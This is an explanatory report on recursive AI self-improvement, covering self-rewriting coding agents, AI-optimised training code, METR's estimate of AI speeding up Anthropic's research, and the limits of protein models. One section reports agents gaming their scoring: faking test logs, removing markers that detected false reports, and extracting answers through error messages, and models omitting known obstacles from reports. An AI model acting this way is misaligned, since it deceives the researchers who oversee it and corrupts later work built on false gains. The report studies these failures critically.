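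Different assumptions could push the result the other way. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth when all stages of development are included. If research inputs had still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below their estimate of 9 per cent. But research inputs have probably grown faster recently too, which would offset some of the rise in r.

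In a note for METR, two of the economists who made the calculation call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

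The hardest part to measure is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by a given amount. Staff surveys are weak evidence because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial that measures how much more productive researchers become when they have more capable AI.

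## Can AI agents improve AI systems in controlled tests?

AI agents can improve their own supporting software, and the code that trains small models, as long as a computer can score each change quickly. They have done much worse on open research questions. Experimenters have rarely checked whether an improved system then makes better improvements, which is what "recursive" requires. In the clearest check, a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine did become better at improving itself, although the language model inside it never changed.

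A fair test of whether an agent has become better at redesigning agents would give the old and new versions the same starting point and computing budget, then compare how much progress each makes. A higher score on an ordinary task is weaker evidence, because an agent can become better at fixing bugs without becoming better at redesigning agents.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus scaffolding, the program that gives the model instructions and tools and runs its commands. Since the scaffolding is a program, the agent can edit it.

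In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more ambitious version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. For example, a new testing tool might help one agent and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment.

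They began with a single agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then works like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has a chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
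3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and faces more if it looks promising.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug fixes, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a less widely used test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a form of peer review.

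Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions, and both did worse. The first kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. It probably did worse because some changes only help several generations later. In the second, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote every modification. The full system's only advantage over this second version was that better agents made the changes, so its better performance is direct evidence of recursion.

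The developers ran these tests themselves, and they picked the best of many agents by its score on the same tasks that guided the agents' development, which inflates that score. But they also report that the new features helped with other models and on other benchmarks, so the agents had not simply adapted to one test.

The experiment also assumes that an agent that scores better in coding is better at modifying itself. This is plausible on SWE-bench, where the same model took the tests and wrote the modifications, but weaker on Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini took the tests and Claude still wrote the modifications. The developers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own coding score did not reliably predict how good its descendants would be. They therefore introduced a measure called metaproductivity to guide the system's search, which *Self-Improvements in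 Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as applying to a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit their own procedure for making modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not retrain its language model, which Zhang and colleagues left for later because of the computing power required. This restriction matters because newer models brought a larger gain than 80 rounds of rewriting the scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81 per cent on the same benchmark in November 2025.

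Weco, which sells code-optimisation agents, applied a similar idea to a machine-learning research agent. Weco describes its usual method as a cycle of proposing a change, applying it, running a test and recording the score. In its newer system, AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the research agent that runs inside it, according to the profile accompanying Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days without human help, the system beat scaffolding that experts had hand-tuned for two years.

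The comparison of eight days with two years covers only calendar time. It leaves out how many hours the experts worked and how much computing power each side used. Weco also calls the result the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, but beating human engineers does not establish that. Weco would need to show that the rewritten agent runs the outer loop better than the original does.

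### Faster training

Other experiments let AI change the code that trains a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that score well on an automatic test. One of the programs it improved was a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs a single calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve made this one 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

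Anthropic has reported much larger gains on a smaller problem. It gives each new Claude model the code for training a small language model on ordinary processors and asks Claude to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

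The gap between 52-fold and 1 per cent is mostly due to how much room each program had for improvement. Code that a person can make four times as fast in a day has not been heavily optimised, whereas Google's engineers had already spent years on the software that trains Gemini. The kernel also accounts for only part of the training time.

Changes to the training method are harder to judge than changes to speed, because the new model has to be better, not just quicker to train. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program for testing such changes. An agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text more accurately.

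*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* reports that Karpathy's agent reduced the prediction error by 2.8 per cent. The project's developers then trained an open model with 14 billion parameters specifically for this task, which reduced the error by 3.1 per cent. Developers often need considerably more computing power to reduce this error by a few per cent, so these small reductions matter.

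A broader test gave less consistent results. AI4AI-Bench, released in August 2026, gives a coding agent four hours on a graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) sums up the outcome as "sometimes, not reliably" and reports that whether an agent could even attempt the task depended almost entirely on how much reasoning it was allowed to do.

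### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High"

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model released outside the company to receive a High rating for AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached that level, and neither did GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version OpenAI added to ChatGPT a week later also has a High rating.

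The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests behind the rating:

- finding out why one of OpenAI's own research experiments failed, given the code and logs
- writing a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy
- improving an already trained model at a given task, within a limit on time and computing power
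- building a machine-learning model from competition data and ranking it against reference solutions

Zvi calls the score on the third test a "huge jump". He thinks the five tests are incomplete on their own but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have seen while using the model. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, Astra and Sol scored very close together, though only Astra got the High rating. A model can therefore be noticeably more useful for AI research than another with a similar score on a general measure. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the difference between narrow and broad capabilities.

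The rating does not mean Astra improves itself without people. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined High as a model that helps every researcher about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, and reserved the next level, Critical, for fully automated AI research. All five tests also begin with a problem somebody else chose, and the researchers know in advance what counts as success.

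### Whole training pipelines

Developing a new model also involves collecting data, choosing an architecture and deciding which results to believe. The *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is meant to cover this wider job. In it, models carry out research on training language models and are scored against published work, human researchers and other leading models.

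A-EVO-Lab claims to have gone further by automating the post-training of a large model. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that is useful for particular tasks. The group says that earlier public demonstrations of autonomous research used models of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. It does not claim that its system matched human researchers.

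A-EVO-Lab reports that, during the run, its system concluded that its measure of progress had become misleading and changed what it counted as evidence. Good researchers often do this, but an agent that can change its own measure can also make a poor result look good, so someone has to check that the new measure is better. The group says the evidence is open to audit, but the claim still comes only from the group itself.

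### Open research questions

In the hardest test, an agent gets a question but no scoring program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The papers' original authors then graded the work.

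The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be reluctant to accept approaches that differ from their own. Still, Kirgis and colleagues' method is better than sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and often inconsistent. Newer models might do better, since Astra received its High rating four months later.

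Part of what the agents lack may be research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the judgements they felt strongly about. Even then, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the choice of preferred proposal only 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time.

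Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, so the model may have anywhere from very little to a moderate amount of this kind of taste. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had much chance to do well. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little reasoning and could not search the web.

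An earlier project, *TastyBench*, asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, though the developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste. Without an agreed measure, it is also hard to train models to have better taste, which may be one reason agents have improved faster at engineering.

### How the loop breaks down

An agent that keeps whatever raises its score will sometimes find ways to raise the score without doing the work. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported that one agent faked a log to make it look as if its code had passed tests that were never run. The developers then tried rewarding agents for not making things up. In some runs, the agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

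bhavsarpratik, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that extracted the answers to a task through error messages instead of solving it, and says that stronger models do this sort of thing more often and more subtly. If so, better agents will need better scoring. A false gain does more damage in a repeated loop than in a single test, because later versions build on it.

People reviewing the work may not catch the problem either. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. The risks OpenAI analyzes include a model altering test results or giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment.

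Legitimate gains tend to level off too. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, the test no longer shows which changes help. The 14-billion-parameter model on Karpathy's task levelled off near its best result and stayed there for more than 300 further training steps. The Cambridge researchers, with collaborators at NVIDIA and Flower Labs, propose a method they say avoids this ceiling. The method might postpone the problem, but any new test still has to measure something people want.

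The last difficulty is that improvements found on small models may not carry over to large ones. Agents have to search on small models because a leading model can take three months or more to train once, whereas autoresearch, at five minutes a run, can test nearly 300 ideas a day. Karpathy reported that about 20 changes found by his agent also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. But both models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about whether the same changes would help a model thousands of times larger.

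### Did the improved systems become better improvers?

The table shows how far each experiment closes the loop.

| Experiment | What the AI improved | Did the improvement help make the next one? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffolding | Yes, compared with leaving the original agent in charge |
| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffolding | Beating human tuning does not settle this |
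| AlphaEvolve | A kernel used to train Gemini | Slightly, by saving 1 per cent of Gemini's training time |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | A small model's training script | No, a separate model did the research |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | A small model's training speed | No, the code was for a test |

Of these, only AlphaEvolve produced an improvement that was used to train the kind of large model that proposed it. This feedback loop is real but very weak. Google would need about 69 separate 1 per cent savings to halve Gemini's training time, and it would probably find the easiest ones first.

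Successive Claude models have become much better at improving training code on Anthropic's task, as recursive self-improvement would require. But Anthropic's researchers directed the development of those models, and the test can't show how much each model contributed to the next.

Some developers now train models to improve AI systems. *Frontis-MA1* describes a 35-billion-parameter model that learned machine-learning engineering by running code and seeing the results, and reports large gains on a benchmark. To make this recursive, the developers would have to let the model improve its own training, then test whether the retrained model finds better improvements than the old one.

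## Is AI already speeding up AI research inside the laboratories?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. People still direct that work. Anthropic removed much of the strongest evidence from the public report, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. OpenAI and Google have instead published evidence suggesting that AI fails at least a fifth of the time on real research tasks longer than about 15 minutes.

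### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of algorithmic progress, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR.

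METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and credit to use them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have just found what they were looking for.

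### Measuring the pace

METR's main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It combines the scores using item response theory, a method examiners also use to compare students who took different exams.

The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

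expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so researchers can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

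To detect an acceleration, researchers fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the second slope by the first. For Anthropic, with October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimates a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

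METR's overall judgement is less precise. It thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The wider range makes sense because the confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the lines, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* METR's concern that the models may have accelerated only on tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and not on "messy" work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

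The first signs of acceleration may have had more mundane explanations. After Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend in spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one high score could be a fluke. Anthropic had also lagged on the index and might only have caught up. Or it might have spent an unusual amount of computing power on a single model, which would bring future progress forward without speeding it up in the long run. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger.

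Later models make a fluke less likely. Anthropic finished training three more models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October and had not released them by the time of the report, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. The unreleased models don't fit a pattern of a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, though Zvi argues that the public models alone still could.

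Catching up is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam says he thinks much of the acceleration in the public record came from Anthropic closing the gap with its rivals. A company that is behind can speed up by adopting methods its rivals have already discovered, even if the industry's best models improve no faster than before.

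### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's internal compute figures for many parts of the training process. Anthropic was still adding compute, but steady growth had already contributed to the earlier pace, so compute could explain the doubling of that pace only if its growth had sped up.

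Other inputs could still matter, such as extra staff or computing power for experiments. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI, so it does not directly contradict METR.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but says this number is very uncertain, according to Infobae. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1, so AI's share raises the old pace to:

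1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or about 1.7

The remaining 20 per cent would have raised the pace to 1.18 without AI. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, so on these figures Anthropic's models improve about 1.6 times as fast as they would if its researchers had no AI.

These are rough figures. If the pace were at either end of METR's confidence interval, the 1.7 would become 1.4 or 2.4, even with the 80 per cent held fixed. The calculation also combines the 80 per cent, which is for October 2026, with the 1.9, which is an average over the preceding year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

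The people METR interviewed said AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them and less by making contributions of its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. For now, this speedup is recursive self-improvement only in the sense Clark calls "prosaic", and it does not show that the improvement could sustain itself.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This counts against the objection that a shortage of computing power will leave AI researchers waiting for their experiments to run. But METR changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its latest assessment. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

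### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. METR disclosed that they did. METR was free to publish its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

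Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

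METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. According to Infobae, researchers at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about how to interpret the full evidence.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods, which competitors could copy, but less convincing for evidence about how well AI performs research tasks. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks of different lengths, and a rival could hardly use these to train a better model. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given how soon Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress. Zvi supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

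### Anthropic's own reports

Before METR's investigation, Anthropic had described a smaller effect. In its April 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview, it wrote that the acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy for its models to show further improvement.

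METR also reviewed the August report, in both a public and a private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace may still have been true, because the report could have understated the acceleration even if the true figure was less than a doubling. The figure of 1.6 calculated above is also less than a doubling.

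Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which according to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, means a doubling of the company's research pace because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Her view is plausible if AI's effect in October was well above the average for the year.

METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. One problem was that the staff survey Anthropic used as evidence had too few participants and its questions were not detailed enough. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

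In September, Anthropic published another measure, an automation index that estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also does not measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude led the least important quarter of the work, the pace of progress might barely change.

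### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa tried to estimate uplift, the gain in a researcher's total output. He says the assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

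Coding is only part of a researcher's job. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, research output is:

Y = Q^β × N^(1−β)

Q is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This version sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values and got nearly the same result:

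| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers use the time AI saves them to think, write and plan experiments. They spend so little time coding that AI must make each hour of coding 23 times as productive to account for the extra code. In the last row, code is a good substitute, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The differences in time spent coding and in productivity per hour almost cancel out when code output rises about eightfold. For a much larger or smaller rise, the elasticity would matter more.

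The model is less robust if the new code is worth less than the old. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for the extra lines would reduce the uplift to about 2.

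Longer code is unlikely to explain the whole rise in code output per person, though. Output was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that the newer models' code is wordy enough to account for that increase.

Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the connections between tasks in a project. Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". AI might complete one 20 times as fast as a person, but the researcher gains little if the task was hardly worth doing. After weighing these problems, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

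An uplift of 2.5 speeds up the company's research by a factor of less than 2.5, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed-up is roughly the labour factor to the power 0.55 multiplied by the compute factor to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 gives a speed-up of about 1.7. This matches AI's share of the acceleration in METR's November report. The agreement may be partly luck, since Kwa's figure describes an earlier period and the exponents are uncertain, but the two calculations are based on quite different evidence.

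### Why staff surveys give much higher numbers

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier, when using Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

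By Greenblatt's formula, a genuine 12-fold uplift would make research almost four times as fast, about twice METR's estimate of the acceleration from all causes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted the smaller gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview. It said Anthropic was very unlikely to be just as well off with no AI if all its technical staff could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and time spent thinking.

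Survey results also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked participants how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported increase was threefold for speed but 1.4-fold to twofold for value. Value can rise less than speed because some of the tasks people finish faster with AI are ones they would otherwise have skipped.

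METR has good reason to distrust such estimates. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did software tasks with or without AI, as assigned at random. They thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Some of the developers were new to AI tools, and the models have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff in late 2026. The error in the developers' own estimates is harder to dismiss. Looking back a year later, METR's survey participants still estimated that their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times as valuable with AI as it would have been without it.

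Kwa explains that METR could not run a new randomised trial to settle the matter because developers now strongly prefer working with AI. Their reluctance to work without it suggests that AI has become more useful to them, but it also means METR cannot use the most reliable method to measure the change.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR tests AI models to estimate their 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. This horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026. The tests include relatively few very long tasks, and METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

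Forecasters have therefore used capability scores to estimate longer horizons. As a rule of thumb, each five points on Epoch AI's index doubles the 80 per cent horizon. This can be off by a fair margin, as when Todd expected about six hours for Mythos Preview but METR's chart showed four. He later used Anthropic's index, AECI, to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate is even less certain because, as hugobowne points out, AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

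Naam argues that all these estimates greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He relies on data that OpenAI published in September and updated in November, and on similar data that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Both companies recorded how often AI succeeded at tasks in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase Naam made to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

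According to Naam, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had predicted.

OpenAI's own description sounds much more impressive. *Research acceleration*, its September post, announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both descriptions can be true, because a system may complete some tasks that would take days and still fail too often on short ones to reach an 80 per cent success rate. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

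Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times programmers with general skills, but an expert in the particular subject might finish up to ten times as fast, and a company's researchers are experts in their own work. If that difference applied in full, it would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. Naam acknowledges this and notes that the AI 2027 forecasters, who wrote a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had warned of such a difference.

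Even with the full 33-fold gap, real horizons would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months if they grew as fast as benchmark horizons, because the gap is about five doublings and each takes four months. This argument fails if Naam is right that real horizons are growing more slowly. But their growth could also look slow because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length. It is hard to separate slower progress from harder tasks in company records, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks.

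METR has also found evidence for Naam's view. In March 2026, it reported that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. Automatic tests can miss poor quality that a colleague would notice.

Naam's data are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks and found that people were still using AI mainly as an assistant. An assistant that fails on a fifth of 15-minute tasks can save a lot of time if its mistakes are quick to spot, but it can't run a research programme alone. The short horizons at OpenAI and Google are therefore stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation than against the claim that AI already speeds up research.

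### What outsiders can check

If AI were making research much faster, discoveries should also arrive faster. In an August 2026 study for METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are a more direct measure of research output than lines of code, and public records don't depend on a company's account of its own work. But the rate of discoveries can also rise without any help from AI if more people join a field or start to publish more of what they find. Companies may also keep their most useful algorithms secret, so the public record could miss an acceleration inside a laboratory.

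Much of the information outsiders need remains secret. Anthropic has not published task-by-task results like those from OpenAI and Google, and METR could not describe in detail the data it saw. Sarma and colleagues found in October that no system sets its own research agenda, but their finding applies only to systems that companies have disclosed. Such omissions can matter, since the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose once METR included the company's unreleased models. When METR's report appeared, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including how the company stands against its safety policy.

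## Would faster AI research remove what protein models still cannot do?

Faster AI research would probably remove some of the limitations of protein models, but overcoming others requires laboratory measurements that nobody has made. Better algorithms could extract more information from existing structures and sequences, and more computing power could produce more simulations. Neither can replace a measurement of how strongly a new kind of drug binds. AI could help laboratories choose experiments and may eventually run them, but progress on these limitations would still depend on how quickly the experiments can be done.

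### What each limitation needs

| Limitation | Main need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Better algorithms | AlphaFold 3 was still improving after 1,000 runs per complex |
| Proteins that switch folds | Better algorithms, then new structures | Alignments often contain traces of folds that AlphaFold 2 missed |
| Irregular proteins with few relatives | Uncertain | AlphaFold often succeeds on designed proteins, which have no relatives but are unusually tidy |
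| Time spent in each shape | More simulation, with measurements to check it | Few experiments measure these proportions |
| Unfamiliar drugs and binding strength | New measurements, or better use of physics | Tiny changes to a drug can have large effects |
| RNA without known relatives | New structures | Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the PDB |
| Mutations that change a protein's shape | New measurements | Buel and Walters found no database of such mutations |
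| Disordered regions | New kinds of measurement | Most experiments measure only averages |

Faster AI research could help directly with fold switching. Where an alignment already contains traces of a fold that AlphaFold 2 missed, AI agents could try thousands of ways to extract them without waiting for laboratory experiments. But they would soon run short of test cases, because biologists have solved both folds of only about 90 fold-switching proteins, too few to easily tell a method that works from one that has memorised the answers.

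Simulation also needs no laboratory. A company with more chips could produce far more than the roughly 200 milliseconds of simulated motion in BioEmu's training data. But as Outeiral points out, models trained on simulations inherit the simulations' defects, including very approximate formulas for energy. More simulation of the same kind would repeat those errors. BioEmu's developers used laboratory measurements of protein stability to correct some of them.

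Drug binding is difficult to predict because two almost identical molecules can bind very differently. Outeiral gives the example of doramapimod, an experimental anti-inflammatory drug, and the series of similar molecules it belongs to. Adding or removing one methyl group (a carbon atom with its hydrogens) changes the potency of a molecule in this series 250-fold. A chemist can explain the difference from the structure, and physical simulations can estimate it fairly well. Models like AlphaFold can't even predict how the molecule's position in the protein's binding pocket changes.

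Outeiral thinks models might learn the physics from many sets of near-identical molecules, each with a crystal structure and a measured binding strength. Drug companies have such data, but little of it is public. Alternatively, models could use physics directly, much as language models use calculators, though he doubts that adding an existing physical model would be enough. He notes that Demis Hassabis does not think data is the problem. If Hassabis is right, faster AI research would achieve more than the table suggests.

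According to Outeiral's figures, the PDB has grown by only about 7 per cent a year since 2018, and many new entries nearly duplicate old ones.

### How much the laboratory limits the gain

Suppose one cycle of research takes 12 months, of which 40 per cent is laboratory work, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The laboratory work still takes 4.8 months. The rest falls from 7.2 months to 0.7, so the cycle takes about 5.5 months and research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast.

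Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *L* is the laboratory's share of the original time and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, then:

gain = 1 / (*L* + (1 − *L*)/*s*)

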